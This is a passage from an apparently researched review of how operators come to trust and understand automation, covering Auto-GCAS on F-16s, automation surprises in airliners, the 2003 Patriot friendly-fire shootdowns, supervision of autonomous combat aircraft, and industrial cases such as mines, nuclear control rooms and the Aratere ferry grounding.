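These marks are hard to interpret as a measurement. The pilots judged the system's capability as well as their own trust, so a mark on the line doesn't mean that their trust matched what Auto-GCAS could do. A mark just below the line is odder, because it means the pilot thinks the system deserves more trust than they give it, which may mostly reflect a professional habit of caution. One engineer, predicting where pilots would fall, drew two points, one for trust that Auto-GCAS would save the aircraft and another for trust that it wouldn't interfere with their flying.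 Two points are more informative than one, since a pilot could easily trust the system in one respect and doubt it in the other.

The test pilots disagreed about how much the system should show them. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display, and the automatic fly-up starts when they meet. The chevrons help pilots anticipate the system and give them a chance to recover first. But a pilot could also use them to gauge how low it is possible to fly. Pilots who test systems during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test systems for operational use wanted them on.

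The worry about low flying has some basis. Three of the 15 pilots said Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. The 98% figure describes past crashes, when pilots had no such protection. If pilots take more risks because they have the system, they may get into situations that the past record doesn't cover, and the figure could be less reliable. Koltai and colleagues suggest a simulator experiment comparing the altitudes of pilots flying with and without the chevrons.

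Other pilots may undervalue the system. Several told the researchers that it would help their colleagues but that they themselves were too good to need it. Some decision makers similarly believed that good pilots don't crash. In response, supporters of Auto-GCAS promoted it as an improvement for combat as well as safety.

False information also spread. The researchers heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but the aircraft didn't have the system. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. Koltai and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to similar names and heavy use of acronyms. A pilot could therefore form a coherent opinion of Auto-GCAS from experience with a different system.

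Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who had helped develop and test the system may have been biased in its favour. Studying pilots who first encountered it in a squadron would be a better test.

### Operational pilots and the stories of saves

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year study of operational pilots, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

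In 2016, researchers reported an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. The pilots' trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation they were in. Only about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, said they had experienced an activation. Most of the others must have based their opinions on briefings, the system's record and what other pilots told them.

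*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports similar findings from interviews in the first year of the field study. Pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, informed their trust, and they too kept a healthy skepticism. The pilots also said that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. If this refers to the pilot's own reputation, pilots have one less reason to switch the system off, because they needn't fear embarrassment if it rescues them. As in the earlier study, the interviews suggested that the display cue might change how pilots fly.

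Pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware, which protected their trust in the system as a whole. In terms of the data/frame model, they kept the frame that Auto-GCAS works and blamed a component for the fault. This is often reasonable, because a failed sensor on one jet is little evidence of a problem with the software on the rest of the fleet. But it could also become a knowledge shield, a way to explain away evidence of a design flaw. A squadron's maintenance records could help distinguish hardware faults from software faults, since a software fault should recur across many aircraft rather than stay with one.

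Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how Auto-GCAS saved a foreign trainee, call sign Ocho, who was flying an F-16 over the American Southwest in May 2016. Ocho began a hard turn and lost consciousness without the usual narrowing of vision beforehand. The trainee next remembered the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeating "recover" over the radio, and the ground approaching fast. Ocho started to pull up, but Auto-GCAS had already begun to roll the jet upright.

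Ocho was unconscious when the system activated, so had to learn from others what it had done. That August the two pilots met the test team at Edwards Air Force Base in California. O'Sullivan said that their squadron briefed pilots on what Auto-GCAS did, but admitted never having really thought about the code and testing behind it. The engineers had come to trust the system through that testing, whereas O'Sullivan had watched it save a student. Test pilots had told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot, rather than a manager or engineer, presented it, so a story like Ocho's probably does a lot to build trust within a squadron.

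The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures at a conference, and NEWSru.co.il reported them in December in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article about Israel buying the system for its own F-16s. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on an undated page that describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as still to come.

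The count is also difficult to turn into a success rate, because it leaves out crashes that Auto-GCAS failed to prevent and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided. Still, a pilot who is unconscious in a dive has few other ways to survive, and other forces have found the record convincing. The Air Force Research Laboratory dates the system's introduction on the F-35 to 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will add it to two more aircraft types.

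### Why Auto-GCAS was easier to understand than most systems

Auto-GCAS has one job, preventing collisions with the ground, and one response, an automatic fly-up. It follows fixed rules, so engineers can trace an unexpected fly-up to the map, the sensors or the calculation. It is also fairly easy to explain to a pilot when the system can fail. For example, it relies on GPS and stored terrain data, so it can't be expected to work properly if either is wrong.

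The engineers also had an unusually long time to develop the system. Work began in 1984 with a version that used a radar altimeter instead of a map and covered only some flight conditions. Funding ran short in 1996, and the project continued with Swedish help. Operational pilots received the system 30 years after work began. A developer who retrains a model every few months can't expect users to build trust in the same way.

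Pilots' trust may not have been as well calibrated as they said. The studies relied on interviews and questionnaires, and didn't measure whether pilots flew lower after getting the system or how often they switched it off. Either measure would be better evidence of reliance than a mark on a graph.

Newer systems may take control in situations where the right response is less obvious. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025 an AI system aboard an experimental jet, the X-62A Vista, detected a simulated missile and evaded it without the pilot's control. To judge an Auto-GCAS fly-up, a pilot only has to ask whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground. But there may be several reasonable ways to evade a missile, so a pilot who would have turned left may struggle to tell whether the AI turned right by mistake or because it had detected something the pilot hadn't.

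## How do military operators judge a machine that surprises them?

Airline pilots had a milder version of this problem in the 1980s, when computers took over much of their routine flying. Earl Wiener, who studied the new cockpits, used to say that pilots asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, add a fourth question, which is how the pilots got into that mode.

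### Surprises in the cockpit

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces the surprise to an earlier mismatch between what the crew think the automation is set to do and what it is actually set to do. Crews usually notice the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without a new instruction, the crew's mental model of it is incomplete, and the displays show little about what it will do next.

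A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to an input, and a mode error is an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. Simpler equipment did nothing unless somebody acted, but a flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, also changes modes by itself. When a pilot has selected the mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, the system switches to another mode if that rate takes the airspeed out of its target range. The rate of descent may then change sharply although nobody has touched the controls.

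One crew had programmed a descent from 31,000 feet, but during the climb air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it kept flying level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew worked out the reason and started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

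Sarter and Woods collected such stories from 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they didn't understand. They had sent the survey to 887 pilots, so those with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. Experience seemed to help. Of the 104 pilots new to computerised cockpits, 54% said they didn't understand some modes, compared with two of the 19 who had flown another aircraft with one.

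Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots abort a takeoff in a simulator. Thirteen didn't realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. A few could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, but had been unable to use that knowledge when they needed it. Only four managed the automation without any errors, and one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

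### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. It changed this policy in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an engagement.

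During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not respond to an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

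The missile label and the missing identification reply were both misleading. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado sent no reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The missing reply was also one of the criteria for the missile label, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe that label.

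The crew had few other ways to check. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the wider airspace. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been the wrong choice against a real missile.

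After the shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

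This was a mode error of the kind Sarter and Woods describe. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless, because the system would still have needed permission to fire. The precaution had in effect made the ready command a command to fire, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley describes a track that did not correspond to a real missile and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. In both accounts the operators thought they were facing a missile, but the story of the misunderstood order comes from Hawley.

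An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch, which Hawley calls hindsight bias. Woods and Sarter found a similar reaction among cockpit designers, who tended to answer reports of trouble by saying that the system had performed as designed and the crew had behaved erratically. Patriot also did what its settings required, but two of those settings together produced a result that the person giving the order did not intend.

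### Why the crews did not doubt the display

Patriot had misclassified tracks in several operational tests before the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's inquiry criticised their training for relying on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

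The Ministry of Defence also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The US Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air. In terms of the data/frame model, the crews had one frame for a missile symbol and had not practised another in which the symbol was a friendly aircraft.

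Crews couldn't easily have learned to doubt the system from experience either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. US crews fired on 11 tracks, two of which were friendly aircraft. That is about one error per 20,000 flights, which is too rare for any one crew to notice. But because enemy missiles were also rare, the errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements.

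The error rate also differed by label. Crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles and were right about nine. They engaged one as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. These numbers are tiny and leave out misclassifications that didn't end in a launch. Still, they suggest that crews needed to trust some labels more than others, which blanket advice to trust the system could not help them do.

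Distrusting Patriot altogether might have been worse. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened its assigned areas and none caused damage. The Board said a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. For a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, it recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

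By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching crews to query the system about its classifications. Hawley found that total training time had hardly increased, and that similar errors still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. The general who asked for the Army's human-factors study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and so has a stake in this argument, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software.

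### Unexpected but correct

Unlike Patriot crews, who doubted their system too little, operators of newer autonomous aircraft could be too quick to doubt theirs. The test pilot Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate an uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that pilots learn to treat unexpected machine behaviour as a malfunction. This makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, because it should do only what it was programmed to do. But a trained agent may find a good solution that its operator hasn't thought of. Search wants operators to expect surprises and judge each one on its merits.

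Pilots can check Auto-GCAS's fly-ups against what they would have done themselves, but a machine that approaches a task differently from a person is harder to judge. Suppose an agent is patrolling a rectangular area and one corner becomes unavailable. A person would probably follow the new boundary, but Search points out that the agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. An operator who sees only the flight path may be unable to tell whether the agent has found a better route or has a fault in its map.

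Search's own example is less encouraging. In the first live flight to use the autonomy core, the software that all versions of the aircraft share, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area, and its only real choice was which way to turn to stay inside it. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, so Search stepped in and commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. An expert on the system was on call throughout.

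The article doesn't explain what was wrong with the turn or what caused it. The turn is also the only surprise from a live flight that Search describes, and he treated it as an error. The claim that agents will surprise their operators by being right is therefore based on reasoning about how trained software works. The flight is better evidence that operators need a safe way to intervene before they understand what has happened.

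*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from military doctrine. Many Western armed forces use mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to choose the method. The paper argues that people should command capable machines in this way rather than control their every action. Its argument is conceptual, and it shares a difficulty with mission command, which depends on commander and subordinate understanding a problem in the same way. A commander can check a lieutenant's understanding by asking them to explain the plan back before setting out.

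### A manual for supervising agents

Search reviewed the Air Force's draft operating manuals for these aircraft and found nothing in the service's guidance that teaches an operator to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". The article proposes a separate manual that would apply to any aircraft running the same software.

The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. People think in terms of missions, so a pilot with 20 years in close air support might struggle to switch to bombing missions in another aircraft. An agent trained on close air support in a rectangular area might make that switch easily but fail at close air support in an area of a different shape. The manual would therefore rate smaller tasks, such as avoiding a boundary or timing a weapon release, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those the agent had trained in.

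The ratings would use measured probabilities instead of intuition. Developers would run the agent many times in simulators and give operators a "heatmap" of how reliable it is at each task. The ratings would also depend on how much attention the operator can give the agent. Someone landing a drone with a joystick can handle one aircraft, while someone supervising patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy might be free to give a command only once every five minutes, and a drone flying at 800 kilometres per hour covers 67 kilometres in that time. The manual would rate the same task as harder for the agent when the operator can give commands so rarely.

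Counting attention is a sensible addition, as the Patriot crew's single minute shows. But Search measures attention mainly by how often an operator is free to give a command, whereas the general complained about people who had plenty of time and had stopped paying attention.

### Would the probabilities hold in combat?

Search acknowledges that operators would have to judge how far training conditions match live combat. For example, a hypothetical agent stays inside its boundary on 99% of flights with clean sensor data and on 80% of flights under jamming. If jamming affects a tenth of the simulated flights, the manual will give the agent's reliability as 97%. If jamming affects 60% of flights in combat, the true figure will be about 88%. A manual that lists the two conditions separately avoids this error if operators know when an enemy is jamming them, but no manual can give a figure for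 a condition that nobody thought to simulate.

Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those the crews might face in Iraq, and its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack rather than airspace full of friendly aircraft. Figures measured under these original assumptions could have been accurate and still misled the crews.

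Updates add to the problem. Search points out that even perfect training data can't protect an agent from a bug in its newest software. To be 95% confident that an updated agent fails on fewer than 1% of flights, a test team would need about 300 flights without a failure. A simulator can run those flights in an afternoon, but the team would then have to show that the simulator resembles combat.

Operators need to know how likely the agent is to be right when it has just done something surprising, and even an accurate figure for its overall reliability doesn't measure that. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 turns, 980 correct and 20 wrong, and every wrong turn surprises the operator.

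| Operator | Correct turns that surprise | Wrong turns that surprise | Chance that a surprising turn is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the agent | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Knows the agent well | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The agent is 98% reliable in both rows. The newcomer should usually let a surprising turn continue, while the experienced operator should usually suspect an error, because correct turns rarely surprise someone with a good mental model of the agent. So a manual that tells everyone to expect surprises could help operators in their first month but mislead them after a year. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Even the newcomer would be right to step in if the one surprising turn in five that is wrong could cause a collision, as Search feared.

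### What operators say they would do

Interviews give some idea of how operators judge machines that surprise them, although many interviewees were talking about machines they had not yet used. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as parents of a developing machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically while it was still learning. Once they thought it had matured, the same behaviour would probably lower their trust. For that trust to recover, they would want to understand how the machine had processed the situation, but they worried they might not be able to. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving.

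Search compares the job to handling a dog, which implies less hope that the subordinate will grow up. The parental view could make pilots patient with a system that really is improving. It could also keep them from questioning that view when they should, since almost any error can be explained as immaturity. Software doesn't mature as steadily as a child, since updates can introduce new errors.

Drone operators with flying experience sound less forgiving. Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six of them, one with a military background, for *Trustworthy UAV relationships*. When discussing trust in a single drone, the operators most often mentioned their own past experience, followed by information about the drone's current state. One said that if a drone on trial suddenly turned round and nobody knew why, the team would be much more likely to bring it down manually. Another described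 losing all trust after a fault once the drone flew out of sight, because there was then no other way to check on it.

That operator's response shows that, in practice, judging a surprise on its merits requires a source of information other than the machine's own report. The Patriot crew had no such source for the Tornado. A drone team can sometimes read the flight log afterwards, and one operator felt more at ease after learning that the autopilot's manufacturer was responsible for a fault.

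One operator in the study also imagined a case in which surprising behaviour would be correct. Half the drones in a swarm suddenly land because a crewed aircraft is approaching, while the other half keep flying because they are too far away from it to need to land. This would alarm an operator who didn't know the rule. Teaching operators the rule beforehand would solve this, but that works only for behaviour that designers have specified, not for a solution that an agent finds for itself.

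None of the six interviewees had flown a swarm, and half had academic backgrounds. Parnell and colleagues note that past experience may have come up so often because the interviewers asked about it. The results are therefore more useful as a list of what operators look for than as a ranking.

### Planning and targeting tools

Users of a planning tool may have time to examine a surprising plan before it is carried out. MACHINA is software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for tracking satellites. Operators give it objectives, such as keeping watch on one satellite, and it works out where and when to point each telescope. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about MACHINA with seven or eight people (the paper gives both figures). Three were testing the software during development, and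 the rest were future users.

Operators wanted to know which objectives had produced a schedule, and to play it forward before it ran. One complained that observations failed for reasons users couldn't see. During a group interview, Space Force operators drew the display they would like on a whiteboard. Its timeline would scroll back to past observations, with successes in green and misses in red, and forward to planned ones. Another view would show the weather at each telescope, so an operator could tell a miss caused by cloud from one that needed investigating.

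Operators also wanted to decide for themselves which satellites mattered most, because the software would have no information about political events or a change in the commander's intentions. This gives them a reasonable way to judge a surprising schedule. If the schedule conflicts with something they know that isn't in the software, they should change it. Otherwise, they can look for the objective behind it. Whether they would do this on a busy night is unknown, because the study recorded what people said they needed, mostly before they had relied on the tool.

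*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an hour of targeting in which a person and an AI system assess whether the expected harm to civilians from a planned attack is proportionate to its military advantage. In the first 30 minutes, trust and shared awareness rise and the AI gains authority. Trust then collapses because the situation is so uncertain, and the AI quickly loses its authority. These changes in authority follow from equations the modellers chose, in which trust and shared awareness increase the AI's authority and uncertainty reduces it. No human took part, so the simulation can't show whether a planning officer would notice a bad recommendation.

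Press reports can make the evidence on AI targeting look stronger than it is. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters to friendly fire in Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter. US Central Command declined to comment because the incident was under investigation. Before the cause was known, New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* used the shootdown as a warning about automated weapons, but the connection with AI was the magazine's inference. In the Tornado case, the British public learned about the missing codes and faulty identification equipment from an official summary published 14 months after the shootdown.

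## How do industrial workers keep understanding a process that runs itself?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself keeps industrial operators from understanding their process as well as their experience should allow. The operators of a refinery or a power station watch the same process on every shift, sometimes for decades, whereas Patriot crews met so few real missiles that they could hardly learn from experience when their system was wrong.

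### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate whatever they can specify and leave people with the rest, which is watching the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings swing up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own adjustment was wrong. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so they need more skill than normal.

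Operators also need to know how the process behaves. They learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. They need a running picture of the plant's current state as well. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who has to take over at once starts without it.

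Watching the process is no easier, because experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller can hold the level steady by opening a valve further and further, and the level won't drop until the valve is fully open.

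Better automation gives operators less practice at taking over. If a plant with five crews needs ten manual takeovers a year, each crew handles about two. If engineers cut the number to one a year, each crew will handle about one every five years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. The first operators to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have.

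Later research on pilots changes one part of this argument. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but did more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

*Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control* (Wiggins, Auton and colleagues, 2024) examines how workers maintain such skills. Twenty-one electricity transmission controllers in Australia and New Zealand took the same online test twice, a year apart. One task was to find the fault in a network diagram as quickly as possible. Years of experience explained only 2% of the variation in the second scores. The first year's scores explained another 21%, recent training 4%, and how exciting the controllers found their job 28%.

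This fits Bainbridge's view that hours of watching don't count as practice. But the controllers rated their excitement in the same year as the second test, and people who are good at a job may find it more exciting. With only 21 people, the percentages could also look very different in another group.

### From the plant floor to the screen

Moving to a control room also removes many of the cues workers learned from. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied this change in the 1980s at several companies, including three paper mills, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Pulp mill operators had judged the process partly by its look, sound, smell and feel. A Los Angeles Times (1988) review of Zuboff's book calls what replaced this "intellective work", in which people spend most of the day turning data on a screen into useful knowledge.

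One advantage of the screen over smelling the pulp is that an operator can look up last week's readings. However, the operator now has to work out what a reading indicates about the pulp, and whether the sensor is accurate, before deciding what to do.

An underground mine in Australia began using automated loaders in 2022. For *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas interviewed ten people there, including five control-room operators, and spent three days observing. Some operators ran one loader and others ran up to three. Their screens showed camera views, readings from the loaders and silent visual alarms, but they could no longer hear the machine or feel it vibrate. They found it hard to stop the tyres slipping because they couldn't see the road clearly, so the mine fitted another camera to the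 rear of the loader.

The operators filled in what the screens lacked by talking to dispatchers, supervisors and each other. They had less contact with the crew underground, who worked a different shift, and they reported feeling isolated. Zuboff had expected efficient companies to draw workers into solving problems together, but automation in this mine had reduced the conversation they would need to do so.

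Erik Lund's doctoral thesis, which includes a case study of autonomous transport in a Swedish mine, reports a similar risk. According to Luleå University of Technology's summary, *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026), operators become more central as they monitor and intervene across a whole system, but their work may become more rule-bound and less social. These detailed accounts of two mines can't show how common the problems are.

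### Misreading a nuclear control room

*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 reportable events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Two analysts read each report and marked whether it involved a problem with a procedure, such as a skipped step, or with the interface. The interface played a part in 22 events. In one, an operator thought the symbol "O" meant that an isolation valve was closed, when it meant open. In another, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong button in a dense group of similar ones.

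The paper overstates its results when it says that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural error. Procedural problems occurred in 19 of the 22 events that involved the interface (86%) and 27 of the other 37 (73%). The odds of a procedural problem were 2.35 times as high in the interface events, but the likelihood was only about 1.2 times as high, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). The analysts also counted an interface problem only if it had plausibly influenced what the operator perceived, decided or did, which built in some overlap with procedural errors.

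The individual cases are more useful than the ratio. The operator who misread the valve symbol had a clear but wrong mental model of the display, and paying more attention to the screen would not have corrected it. Xiao and colleagues then had six graduate students carry out 518 checks in a simulator that contained similar traps. The students made 22 errors, six of them from confusing similar names or codes.

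### The grounding of the Aratere

On the night of 21 June 2024, the New Zealand ferry Aratere ran aground shortly after leaving Picton with 48 people on board. Its crew had misjudged the automation twice. The officer directing the ship switched on the autopilot and pressed a button to start the next programmed turn, expecting a change of 3 degrees. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026) found that the ship had passed that turning point 36 seconds earlier. The autopilot had already locked onto the following 34-degree turn, and it steered the ferry towards the shore.

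After 31 seconds the master noticed and ordered a crew member to steer by hand. The crew member pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. A second officer pressed the same button and the master tried another console, but neither attempt worked.

The ferry's operator, Interislander, had replaced the steering controls a few weeks earlier. Unlike the old system, the new one transferred control between consoles only if their rudder commands were within 2 degrees of each other. The wheel didn't match the autopilot's turn, so control didn't transfer. Holding the button down for five seconds would have forced the transfer, but neither the crew nor the managers ashore knew that. The crew eventually moved the rudders with a separate set of levers, too late to avoid the shore. The ship was aground less than two minutes after the master noticed the turn, but nobody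 was hurt.

The crew had good reason to believe that the button worked. The ferry had made 83 crossings with the new system, and crews normally lined up the controls before transferring them. This is good practice, but it kept them from noticing the new condition. An executive at KiwiRail, which owns Interislander, told RNZ (2024) that a single push had worked on every sailing until that night. But crew members told the Commission about an earlier transfer problem similar to the one in the accident. That problem was a chance to question their understanding of the button before the accident. During the accident, they got no clear message explaining why the transfer had failed, so they learned little from each attempt.

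The Transport Accident Investigation Commission considers it very likely (above 90% probability) that a crew trained on these features would have regained control in time. It also criticises the bridge team's inadequate briefing and unclear roles, which made the first mistake harder to catch.

Training alone might not have fully solved the problem. In July 2025, when the company already knew about the 2-degree condition, another transfer went wrong on the same ship, leaving one rudder under the autopilot while the other followed manual steering. The crew called off their approach and recovered. The supplier, Kongsberg, then widened the limit to 15 degrees and added a status message to the screen.

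### How understanding gets lost between people

Before the grounding, several people had held part of the knowledge that the crew needed, or had known that something was missing.

| What someone knew | Who knew it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The crew needed training from the manufacturer | The first project manager | It went on a form that nobody followed up, and the contract left training out |
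| How to operate the new controls | Kongsberg's technician | One master got a "5-minute handover" and passed it on when there was a chance |
| The manual didn't describe this ship's set-up | The installation contractor | The contractor recommended a new manual, but nobody acted on it |
| The system was setting off numerous alarms | The crew | Managers ashore said the system was safe while they worked on a fix |

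The phrase "like-for-like" contributed to this. Engineers used it to mean that the new equipment did the same job to the same standard, but managers took it to mean that the controls would also work the same way for the people using them. Interislander's rules exempted like-for-like replacements from its formal review of changes, the process most likely to have revealed the difference.

Written instructions can also become outdated after an update. In one of the Chinese nuclear events, the procedure used an old name for a piece of equipment, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

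Operators also lose knowledge at shift handovers, though less noticeably. At the Australian mine, Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues found that operators had the information needed to brief the next shift, but handovers were short and varied from person to person. On ships, the layout of the screen can cause problems. Dynamic positioning systems hold a vessel in place automatically, for example while it unloads at sea, and their operators can arrange the displays as they like. For a chapter in Johnsen and Porathe (2021), *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations*, Hurlen drew on interviews with operators and instructors, observation of simulator training and incident reports. One interviewee complained that the last person at the desk "might think he is the world champion" and have rearranged everything, so that the next operator misses warning signs. Another said that people don't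 use information unless it is already on the screen.

Operators in a remote control room and people on the ground may also have different information about the site's layout. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless haul truck and a water cart with a driver. The control-room operator had directed the truck to turn at an intersection that was in the control system but not signed or marked on the ground. The cart's driver didn't know which way the truck would go.

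Maintenance and recovery crews face a similar risk because they can't see the state of the machines they approach. To someone standing beside it, a driverless truck waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped after losing their network connection, as the system required. The mine sent two workers to recover them manually, and the trucks drove forward as the workers were trying to board.

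### Stable processes and rare events

Industrial workers still have an easier time learning to understand their systems than military crews do. A ferry sails the same route several times a day. No enemy is trying to mislead its crew, so an operator who sees an odd reading can usually assume a fault. Many industrial machines can also stop while people work out what is wrong, whereas a missile crew can't pause an attack. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

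The industrial records are also longer. Hurlen uses ten years of figures on dynamic positioning, in which up to 27 incidents a year were blamed on human error, though Hurlen traces most such errors to poor design. By comparison, US Patriot crews fired on 11 tracks during the 2003 Iraq war.

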